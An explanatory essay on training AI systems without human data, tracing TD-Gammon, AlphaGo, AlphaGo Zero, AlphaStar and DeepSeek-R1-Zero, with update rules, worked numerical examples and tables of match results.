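# Training AI without human data, from TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

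## What it means to train without human data

Training without human data means letting an AI system learn a task from the results of its own attempts instead of from records of how people did it. Researchers have switched to this approach several times since the early 1990s, first in backgammon, then in Go, chess and video games, and in 2025 in language models that solve mathematics problems. They did so partly because expert records are expensive and for some tasks do not exist, and partly because they suspect that a system that copies experts will never get far past them. The drawback is that a system that did not learn from people may act in ways that people neither expect nor understand.

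### Learning from examples and learning from results

Supervised learning on human data, or imitation, uses pairs of a situation and what a person did in it. In Go, a pair is a board position and the move an expert played there. The learner is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. It takes the position as input and gives a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts the parameters to make the expert's move more probable. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) calls the expert's answer a "teacher signal" because it supplies the correct output for every input.

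In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns without being shown the correct actions. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The reward often comes late. A backgammon game between people lasts 50 or 60 moves and the winner is known only at the end, so the algorithm has to divide credit for the result among all the moves.

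The two methods are closer than they sound. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, used both, and Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, give an update rule for each. With p(a|s) for the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, the rules are:

Imitation: change in parameters ∝ gradient of log p(a|s)

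RL: change in parameters ∝ z × gradient of log p(a|s)

In the imitation rule, a is the move a person played, and the update makes it more likely. In the RL rule, a is the program's own move, and z is +1 if the program won and −1 if it lost. One game is weak evidence of which moves are good, since a winner also plays bad moves and the update reinforces those too. Over many games, though, good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, so their probability rises. The RL rule uses no human moves and does not keep the program close to human play.

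In a game, the learner needs an opponent, and self-play supplies one. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as the learner playing against copies or past versions of itself. Reinforcement learning does not require self-play. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has no opponent and instead answers questions, and a program checks the answers.

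The terms policy and value also come up with nearly every system. The policy is the rule that gives a probability for each action. The value is an estimate of the final result from a given position, such as the expected outcome on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). AlphaGo had separate networks for policy and value, while its successor AlphaGo Zero had one network with both outputs. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's self-taught backgammon program, had only a value network. It chose moves by scoring the position after each legal move and taking the best.

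### Elo ratings

Researchers usually report playing strength in Elo, a scale on which only the gap between two ratings matters. If A has rating R(A) and B has rating R(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A player rated 230 points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.575)), or 79% of the time, which is the figure Silver and colleagues give for that gap. (They print the formula with e in place of 10, which would make it 64%.)

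The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. The AlphaGo team fixed its scale to the published rating of a human professional, while the team behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, anchored its internal tests to a bot that never acts. Ratings from different papers therefore cannot be compared. Elo also gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This limitation matters a great deal in StarCraft, though little in some other games.

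### The KL penalty

A training run can reward success and still hold the learner near human behaviour. The usual tool is the KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. Let p be the learner's policy and q a reference policy, often one that imitates people. Then

KL(p, q) = sum over actions a of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

and the learner maximises its expected reward minus β × KL, where β sets how much the distance costs.

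Suppose the human reference picks the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%. A learner that does the same has a KL of zero and so no penalty. A learner that splits its choices evenly has a KL of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51. If the first action wins 50% of the time and the second wins 60%, moving from the human split to the even one raises the chance of winning from 51% to 55%, a gain of 0.04. The penalty is larger than this gain when β is 0.1 (0.051) but smaller when β is 0.01 (0.005). As the human probability of an action falls towards zero, the KL from choosing it regularly grows without limit, so a large β can keep a learner away from a good action that people almost never take.

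It also matters which policy the penalty uses as its reference, and whether that reference changes during training. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues penalised AlphaStar throughout its RL for moving away from a policy that imitated human players. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used a KL penalty for R1-Zero, with a small β of 0.001, but they replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps. Over a run of 10,400 steps, that penalty limits how fast the model changes much more than how far it ends up from its starting point.

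### Pretraining

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. People wrote most of that text, so the network is learning to imitate human writing. The network at the end of pretraining is called a base model. Developers have usually fine-tuned the base model on examples of good answers before applying RL. Applying RL directly to the base model is called zero-RL, which is the source of the "Zero" in R1-Zero.

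### Where people come in

Examples are the most visible and easily counted human contribution to a learning system, but designers can also supply features, which are quantities computed from the raw input because experts consider them important. AlphaGo's policy network received 48 layers of information about the board, including the number of empty points next to each chain of stones and the outcome of a ladder, a standard capturing sequence.

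People also supply the rules, or a simulator that applies them. AlphaGo Zero used the exact rules of Go to look ahead during each move and to score finished games. Someone also has to choose the reward. This is simple in Go, where a game has a winner, and much harder for an essay. The architecture builds in assumptions too. For example, a network built for images suits a board where the same pattern can appear in different places.

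The choice of training problems determines much of what a language model can learn, though it is easy to overlook because a board game has only one problem. DeepSeek's mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads. Guo and colleagues needed a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer, so they left out proofs, whose correctness was difficult to determine.

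The human inputs to six systems compare as follows.

| System | Human examples | Input and features | Rules or simulator | Reward | Architecture and search | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon (1989) | Recorded expert games | Raw board plus handcrafted expert concepts | Backgammon rules | None; training copies the experts | Multilayer network | Backgammon |
| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | None | Raw board at first; later versions add Neurogammon's features | Backgammon rules and dice | Result of the game, including double-stake wins | Multilayer network; later a short look-ahead search | Backgammon |
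| AlphaGo (2016) | 29.4 million positions from strong players' online games, plus 8 million for a faster, simpler policy | 48 feature layers; handcrafted local patterns | Go rules | Win or loss | Separate policy and value networks; tree search | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Stones and recent board history | Go rules, including the board's symmetries | Win or loss | One network shaped to the board grid; tree search | Go |
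| AlphaStar (2019) | 971,000 replays of human games | Unit lists, camera view, summary of a human strategy | The StarCraft II game | Win, draw or loss; bonuses for following human strategies | Networks with attention and memory; a league of opponents | One-against-one StarCraft II |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly human text; no worked solutions during RL | Text, in a template that puts reasoning before the answer | Answer keys, a compiler, test cases | Correct answer and correct format | Language model with 671 billion parameters | Mathematics, code, science and logic questions |

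"Zero" has meant different things for different systems. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* used "zero knowledge" for a network that received only a raw description of the board. The strongest versions of TD-Gammon did not meet that standard because they used handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor handcrafted features. R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning on human examples, but its base model had already been pretrained on a far larger amount of human text.

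Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing under the first three. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, a network suited to patterns that recur across the board, the rules, and a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries, and it learned none of these from play. Marcus points out that an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games came closer to a blank slate, since it worked from the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, with no rules and no search.

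There is little dispute about the facts, only about what to call the result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues themselves list the rules, the scoring method, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries as knowledge the program used. Marcus has the stronger case if "tabula rasa" means that people built in nothing. A narrower sense, random starting parameters and no human examples, is still useful because it isolates one human input. From here on, "tabula rasa" has this narrower sense, and the other inputs are named each time.

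### Does human data cap performance, or only speed up learning?

People often drop human examples because they think the examples limit how well the system can perform. This ceiling hypothesis is older than the Go programs. Tesauro observed that backgammon and Othello experts had reversed many beliefs they once held almost unanimously, so a program that copied the experts of any one year would copy their mistakes. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on performance. Guo and colleagues applied the argument to language models, writing that training a model to reproduce human reasoning keeps it from exploring better ways of reasoning that no person would use.

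Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human raters also limit a system when they judge its output in advance. If an expert scores an AI system's cake recipe before anyone bakes it, the system can never discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. This limit applies even if the system learns without human examples. If people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the reward measures a consequence and the limit goes away, although humans still supply the reward. They also note that experience and human data are "not exact opposites", because a dog learns only from experience, and much of its experience is of people.

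The rival view is that human data gives a learner a head start and does no harm. Imitation lets the learner skip the long stage of making random moves, and RL can then correct the experts' mistakes. In a hard enough task, the head start may decide whether the system learns at all. Vinyals and colleagues count roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step of StarCraft II. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft. Human replays contain the thousands of precise steps needed to make aircraft effective, which random variation is very unlikely to produce.

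The head-start and ceiling views are both compatible with the idea that a system which only imitates will probably stay near the level of the people it copies. They differ on what happens when a system imitates first and then practises by RL. On the head-start view, this system leads early, but a tabula rasa learner eventually catches up. On the ceiling view, the tabula rasa learner overtakes it and stays ahead. A fair test would train the same network twice with the same computing power, once from human examples and once from random parameters, until neither improves. Famous matches rarely meet that standard. AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo in its inputs, network and search as well as in its lack of human games, so a match between them cannot show which change mattered. Later work on chess and open Go engines came closer to a fair test.

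### Legibility and human-likeness

Training without human data can reduce a system's legibility and human-likeness, as well as its performance. Legibility is how well people can understand why a system acts as it does from its behaviour, internals or written reasoning. Human-likeness is how closely its choices match those people make in the same situation.

The simplest measure of human-likeness is move prediction. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues took positions from professional Go games and counted how often the network gave its highest probability to the move the professional played. A perfect score is impossible, because good players choose different moves in the same position. A low score is ambiguous, because a program may differ from humans by playing worse or better.

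For tasks that people and machines do together, a more practical measure is how well the system works with human partners. Researchers can pair it with a person in a cooperative game and compare the score with the one it gets when paired with a copy of itself. A much lower score with the person suggests that the copies rely on private conventions. Vinyals and colleagues warn of a similar problem in competitive games, where strategies learned through self-play may not be effective against humans.

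Legibility is harder to assess. One approach is to look inside the network. Tesauro inspected the connections from TD-Gammon's board inputs for patterns that a backgammon expert might recognise. Researchers now use probing, in which they train a small model to read a concept, such as whether a chess king is under attack, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

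Language models offer another route, because they write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. For R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues scored one part of readability as the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the intended language. This score detects switching between English and Chinese in mid-argument, but it doesn't measure whether the argument is clear or whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for a machine's reasoning. If they are right, training for results alone could push models away from text that people can read.

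A system can be understandable to people without behaving like them, and the reverse is also possible. A chess program may choose a move no grandmaster would consider, then print the line of play it calculated so that a strong player can check it step by step. A network that predicts human moves very well may still consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

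## Backgammon, 1989 to 1998: Neurogammon learns from experts and TD-Gammon from itself

Backgammon gave researchers an early chance to compare learning from experts with learning from self-play, because Gerald Tesauro of IBM built strong programs of both kinds. Each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 points according to the dice, and the first to take them all off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker, or blot, sends it back to the start, while two or more checkers on a point block the opponent. A win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken any checkers off. There are 21 possible dice rolls each turn and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so a program can't search far ahead and has to judge positions well instead.

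Tesauro trained Neurogammon on recorded expert games and gave it handcrafted features for concepts such as the strength of a blockade and the chance that the opponent will hit a blot. It convincingly won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but it played only as well as a strong intermediate human player. He then built TD-Gammon, partly to see how learning from self-play would compare with learning from experts.

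### The TD(lambda) update

TD stands for temporal difference, a family of methods that Sutton (1988) introduced. TD-Gammon's network predicts the result of the game from each position. The algorithm doesn't wait for the end of the game to correct a prediction, but compares it with the prediction one move later. Less of the game remains by then, so the later prediction is usually the better one. The rule for changing the network, called TD(lambda), is:

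w(t+1) − w(t) = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × sum over k = 1 to t of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k)

Here w is the network's weights, t numbers the positions in the game, and Y(t) is the network's estimate of the result from position t. The learning rate α keeps each change small. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much the estimate for position k would change if each weight increased slightly. Lambda (λ), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the correction applies to earlier positions. At 0 the correction applies only to the current position, and at 1 it also applies in full to all earlier positions, which amounts to training each of them on the final result. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

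Tesauro's first experiments used an α of 0.1 and a λ of 0.7. Suppose one weight's gradients for the first three positions are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.25, and the network gives White a 50% chance of winning from the third position and 60% from the fourth. The weighted sum of the gradients is 0.49 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.418, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.418, or about 0.004. All three gradients are positive, so this slightly raises White's estimated chances in all three positions.

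Self-play began with random weights, and games between random players can last thousands of moves. Tesauro expected little from training on whole games, so he meant it only as a baseline for more sensible methods.

### The same network, trained both ways

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) compared networks with the same design and inputs. Some learned from more than 15,000 positions in which a human expert had chosen the best move, and were trained to score that move above the alternatives. The others started from random weights and learned by self-play, using only the rules, the dice and the result of each game.

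Neither group had handcrafted features, but even the "raw" board description reflected some human knowledge. Sutton and Barto point out in the textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies* that it had separate inputs for a lone checker, which the opponent can hit, and for a pair, which the opponent can't.

On 500 test positions, the expert-trained networks agreed with expert choices more often than the self-taught networks did, but they won fewer games. Against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, the best expert-trained network won 59.4% of games and the best self-taught network won 66.2%. Human beginners win about 40% of games against Gammontool, and experts win about 75%. Gammontool played out the final race for both sides, so the test measured play before that stage. When the two networks played each other, the self-taught one won 55% of 10,000 games.

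Tesauro suggested that this was because the expert-trained networks had learned a quiet, blocking style that resembled human play but led them into complicated positions they could not evaluate. The self-taught networks tended to run and attack. This differed from expert strategy, but they had trained on the positions that their own play produced.

This experiment is much better evidence than a match between two programs that differ in many ways. Its main limitation is that the examples came from one expert and were few compared with the 200,000 games that the best self-taught network played. Tesauro also didn't train a network on the expert's moves and then let it improve by self-play, so we can't tell from the experiment whether human examples permanently limit how well a network plays or just give it a head start.

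The best self-taught network had 40 hidden units, the internal nodes between input and output, and took two weeks to train on an IBM workstation. It won half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon. Self-play with raw board input therefore only matched training on expert examples with handcrafted features. Boyan (1992) soon reimplemented the method and confirmed Tesauro's findings.

### Bringing back human features

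Tesauro next gave Neurogammon's features to a network that learned by playing itself. In the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, he reported that after more than 300,000 training games, a network with 80 hidden units won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon.

| Training | Raw board | With handcrafted features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert examples | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
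| Self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Human-designed features added about 6 or 7 percentage points, and learning from self-play instead of human examples added about 7 or 8, so the two seem to have mattered about equally. The comparison is rough because the 73% network was larger than the raw-board network and trained for longer.

The versions of TD-Gammon that challenged grandmasters had Neurogammon's features and used a formula from the 1970s to decide when to double the stakes. The program's reputation for reaching the top level of play without human knowledge is therefore misleading.

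The match results below come from Tesauro and from Sutton and Barto, who also give the training totals.

| Version | Self-play games in training | Opponents | Result for TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | Lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Several top players | Lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | Lost 1 point over 40 games |
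| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | Won 6 points over 20 games |

TD-Gammon also improved through search. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 considered the opponent's possible rolls and replies before choosing a move, and version 3.0 searched one step further. Because of the dice, a few dozen games are weak evidence of a small difference in skill. Robertie, a former world champion, trailed version 2.1 until the last game of their session, when he went ahead. He judged from the quality of its moves that it was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro concluded that TD-Gammon with a short search was better than any human player.

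### Readable weights and unfamiliar openings

Tesauro described some of the structure in the raw-board network's weights as recognisable to a good player. He printed the input weights of only two of the network's 40 hidden units, which had learned concepts he had not programmed. One unit responded to Black's lead in the race, including how many checkers each side had taken off. The other responded to conditions for a successful attack by Black, such as Black's control of points near home and White's exposed or captured checkers.

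For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", leaving a checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope of securing the point next turn. TD-Gammon instead split the two checkers furthest from home. In 1992 Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis, and a few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting with these rolls had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

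The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. A rollout lets people check a strange move without understanding the network that suggested it, but it doesn't show why the move is good. A rollout also contradicted expert judgment of a move in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a natural-looking play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's move instead advanced two checkers from a defensive point that experts valued to one they thought inferior, and its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point.

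Judging TD-Gammon's moves by games in which it plays both sides is somewhat circular. Tesauro replied that such rollouts had proved reliable even with weaker programs. Tournament results provided separate evidence for the opening moves.

Tesauro argued that a self-taught program is "not hindered by human biases or prejudices". The openings support him, particularly because networks given only the raw board already tended to split their back checkers, before he added any human-designed features. But self-play left its own weaknesses. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's leading players, thought TD-Gammon's judgement in complex positions was far better than his own, but found its technique imperfect in simpler positions where a person could calculate the right play.

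### Why Go and chess were harder

Tesauro thought backgammon was unusually well suited to his method, largely because of the dice. They force self-play into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program may keep playing similar games and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself, as researchers had already found in checkers and Go. The dice also help ensure that games between random players eventually end, which matters because the program learns from the results.

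Dice also make the value of a position easier to learn. A small change on a backgammon board usually changes the probability of winning only slightly, so a network that gives similar positions similar scores can estimate that probability well. In chess, by contrast, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and moving one piece by one square can change the result.

Backgammon also made the start of learning easier. In its first few thousand games, TD-Gammon's network learned an approximately linear rule, which adds up fixed values for features of the board, such as a penalty for exposed checkers and a bonus for blocked points. In backgammon, such a rule already plays better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro suspected that in Go and chess, where a piece's value depends much more on the pieces around it, a linear rule might play worse than a beginner and give the network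 little to build on.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that TD-Gammon succeeded mostly because of self-play and the nature of backgammon, and that temporal-difference (TD) learning contributed relatively little. They replaced TD learning with a very simple method. Their program started with a network whose weights were all zero. In each round, it made a randomly altered copy of the network and played the two against each other for a few games. If the copy won enough of them, the program moved the original weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best network won about 45%, which they believed was close to the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks.

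To explain why this worked, Pollack and Blair measured how often the lead could change. While the two sides could still hit each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%, so almost any move could affect the result. In many other tasks, an early blunder makes the rest of the game hopeless, so the learner gets little information from the remaining moves. They also suspected that self-play in games like chess gets stuck in "mediocre stable states", such as when both sides aim for draws and so never expose each other's weaknesses.

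In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested his old networks against Pubeval. The one with as many hidden units as Pollack and Blair's network won 55.7% of its games. He estimated the gap between the two networks at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, his network won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights stayed so small that it was effectively linear.

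Tesauro was right that the two methods had not produced similar players. But Pollack and Blair's result supports the view that backgammon is a forgiving game to learn. Random changes were enough to find a fairly good linear strategy, though temporal-difference learning was needed to find a much better one.

Early work on Go supported the worry about other games. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first tried a close copy of Tesauro's method on a small 9×9 board, choosing moves partly at random because Go has no dice. The network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak Go program. Another network did so after only 3,000 games. It looked for the same local patterns all over the board, treated the two colours alike and predicted the fate of every point.

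Schraudolph and colleagues got better results by training against other programs than by self-play. The structured network soon learned faster by playing Wally than by playing itself, but after about 2,000 games it became too specialised in beating Wally. After another 1,000 games against a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go, it could reliably beat that program at a low playing level. With this training they returned to human knowledge in another form, because people had written the rules both programs used to choose moves.

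Two later programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, used temporal differences and self-play with more elaborate descriptions of the board. NeuroGo built Go concepts such as territory and connections between stones into its network, while RLGO added up values for small patterns of stones. In their paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues put both at a weak amateur level.

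## Go, 2016 and 2017: AlphaGo with human games and AlphaGo Zero without them

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in a public question session in October 2017 that DeepMind's first attempts at pure self-play in Go were unstable. DeepMind instead started AlphaGo's training with human games, and stopped using them only in a later version, AlphaGo Zero.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No program can search all the continuations, so AlphaGo used a policy network to pick moves worth considering and a value network to estimate who would win from a position without playing it to the end.

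### How AlphaGo used human games

Silver and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo in several stages. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. A second, much simpler policy also learned from human games. It matched the human only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

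The team then trained a copy of the large network by RL, playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After a day, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the millions of positions in 160,000 games provided far fewer independent examples. The team instead generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. So even the first AlphaGo relied on self-play for its value network, because there were too few human games to train one.

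During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It evaluated each new position by averaging two estimates of the result, one from the value network and one from a rollout, in which the fast policy played both sides to the end of the game.

The policy that only imitated humans worked better for suggesting moves in this search than the stronger policy that RL had improved. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, while RL had concentrated the probability on a single best move. Imitation of human play therefore guided AlphaGo's search in matches, as well as providing the starting point for training.

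This version, now known as AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, though he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Its successor, AlphaGo Lee, had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using the full search. The team repeated this process several times, each time with a stronger AlphaGo. This approach was already close to AlphaGo Zero's method.

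AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. David Silver had predicted that score. He explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, in which it misjudged the position for tens of moves. It lost the fourth game because of one of these delusions.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

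AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes the stones on the board and the seven previous positions and produces both a policy p and a value v. Its parameters start out random. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows the tree from the current position down to a new one. At every step it takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U(s,a) = c_puct × P(s,a) × √(sum over b of N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

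P(s,a) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions they reached. The sum counts the visits to all the moves from s, and the constant c_puct sets how much to explore. This formula is a variant of the PUCT rule, and AlphaGo Fan used nearly the same one. U is large for a move that has a high probability or few visits, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

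Suppose c_puct is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to three candidate moves, so the square root is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 10 × 0.60 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.174 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 10 × 0.30 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 10 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.500 | 0.400 |

The next simulation tries C, which looks worst so far but has had only one visit. If the network values the new position at −0.30 for the player choosing the move, C's average falls to −0.20 and its U to about 0.335, for a total of 0.135. The simulation after that tries B.

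When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, called π. Stopping at the 100 visits in the table would give 0.80 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.01 for C. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its move at random with these probabilities, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into P at the start of each search, so that every legal move has some chance of being tried.

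At the end of the game, the program labels every position with π and with the result z, +1 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − sum over a of π(a) × ln p(a) + c × ||θ||²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search. The third, with c at 0.0001, discourages large parameters. If the network valued the example position at 0.10 and the player won, the first term is 0.81 and the second is 0.66. To reduce the loss, training raises v and moves A's probability from 0.60 towards 0.80. The next search starts from better suggestions, so its visit counts become a better target.

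AlphaGo Zero's training signal is much more informative than that of AlphaGo's earlier RL rule, which raised the probability of every move in a won game and lowered the probability of every move in a lost one. AlphaGo Zero has a separate target for each position, so a good move in a lost game can still gain probability. The method also keeps a range of moves under consideration, while AlphaGo Fan had to imitate human play to do this.

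In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. A new version trained on the latest 500,000 games and replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games.

Silver attributed the stability, which earlier attempts had lacked, to the search. In the same question session, Thomas Anthony, who had worked on a very similar algorithm called Expert Iteration, suggested that a learner without look-ahead can learn to steer games toward a position that its current opponent handles badly, even though the position is not really good. With search, the opponent finds a better defence before the network learns to exploit the weakness. Anthony's team had trained without the store of old games or the added noise, and learning remained stable. This is some evidence that neither of those explains the stability, though his team used a different program.

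### What people still supplied

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say the only knowledge of Go they kept was the rules, the scoring method, the grid-shaped input and the board's symmetries. They trained the program with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give any final position a definite score, because the scoring rules people use can be ambiguous if a game stops before the borders are settled. They used the symmetries by adding rotated and reflected copies of positions to the training data. The program also represents each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, because the colours are interchangeable apart from komi.

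All earlier programs had used a rule of thumb that forbids a player to fill its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. The team removed this rule, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn for itself that filling an eye is usually a mistake.

The exact rules are the most important knowledge AlphaGo Zero kept, since its search depends on computing the result of moves nobody has played. In Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned against drawing general lessons about intelligence from AlphaGo Zero's success. He expected the approach to fail in areas such as language and robotics, which have more complicated states and no clear objective.

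The design also drew on years of human experience with what works in a Go program, although the training data included no human games. The network came from research on image recognition, and an automatic procedure tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. Julian Schrittwieser, one of the lead authors, said in the question session that lessons from all the previous versions had gone into AlphaGo Zero.

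### Training runs and match results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games, with a network of 20 residual blocks. (A residual block adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.) AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the exact version that had played Lee Sedol, under the same two-hour time limits. The second run took about 40 days and 29 million games, with 40 blocks, and the program then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a later version than AlphaGo Lee.

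AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score and its highest Elo rating therefore came from different networks. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move, which included the 40-day network.

| Version | Results against people | Human games in training | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Networks | Playing hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | Yes | Yes | Separate policy and value | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
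| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Yes | Yes | Separate, larger | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes, at the start | Yes | One combined residual network | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | No | No | One combined residual network | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

(GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.) When AlphaGo Zero played its network's most probable move without searching, its Elo rating was 3,055. That is slightly below AlphaGo Fan with search and more than 2,000 points below AlphaGo Zero with search.

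AlphaGo Zero replaced human games with a very large amount of computation. It played matches on four TPUs, which Etzioni mistook for the training hardware and found remarkable. Training needed far more. Each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds, so at roughly 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take about 390 million seconds. To fit them into three days, DeepMind would have had to run about 1,500 searches at once.

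The results show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games. One successful run is enough to establish this, whatever else changed between versions. The success was also a surprise. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that beforehand he would have put the odds of matching the earlier systems at about 50–50.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The idea that AlphaGo Zero was stronger because it lacked human games is the ceiling hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from comparisons with three human-trained programs.

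### Self-play against pure imitation

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same 20-block design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves and results of human games on the KGS server. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

The two programs shared a network design, so architecture can't explain the result. But this experiment compares RL with imitation alone, and nobody had proposed stopping at imitation. AlphaGo itself had gone on to self-play. Like Tesauro's 1992 backgammon experiment, this one didn't compare self-play from scratch with self-play that starts from imitation.

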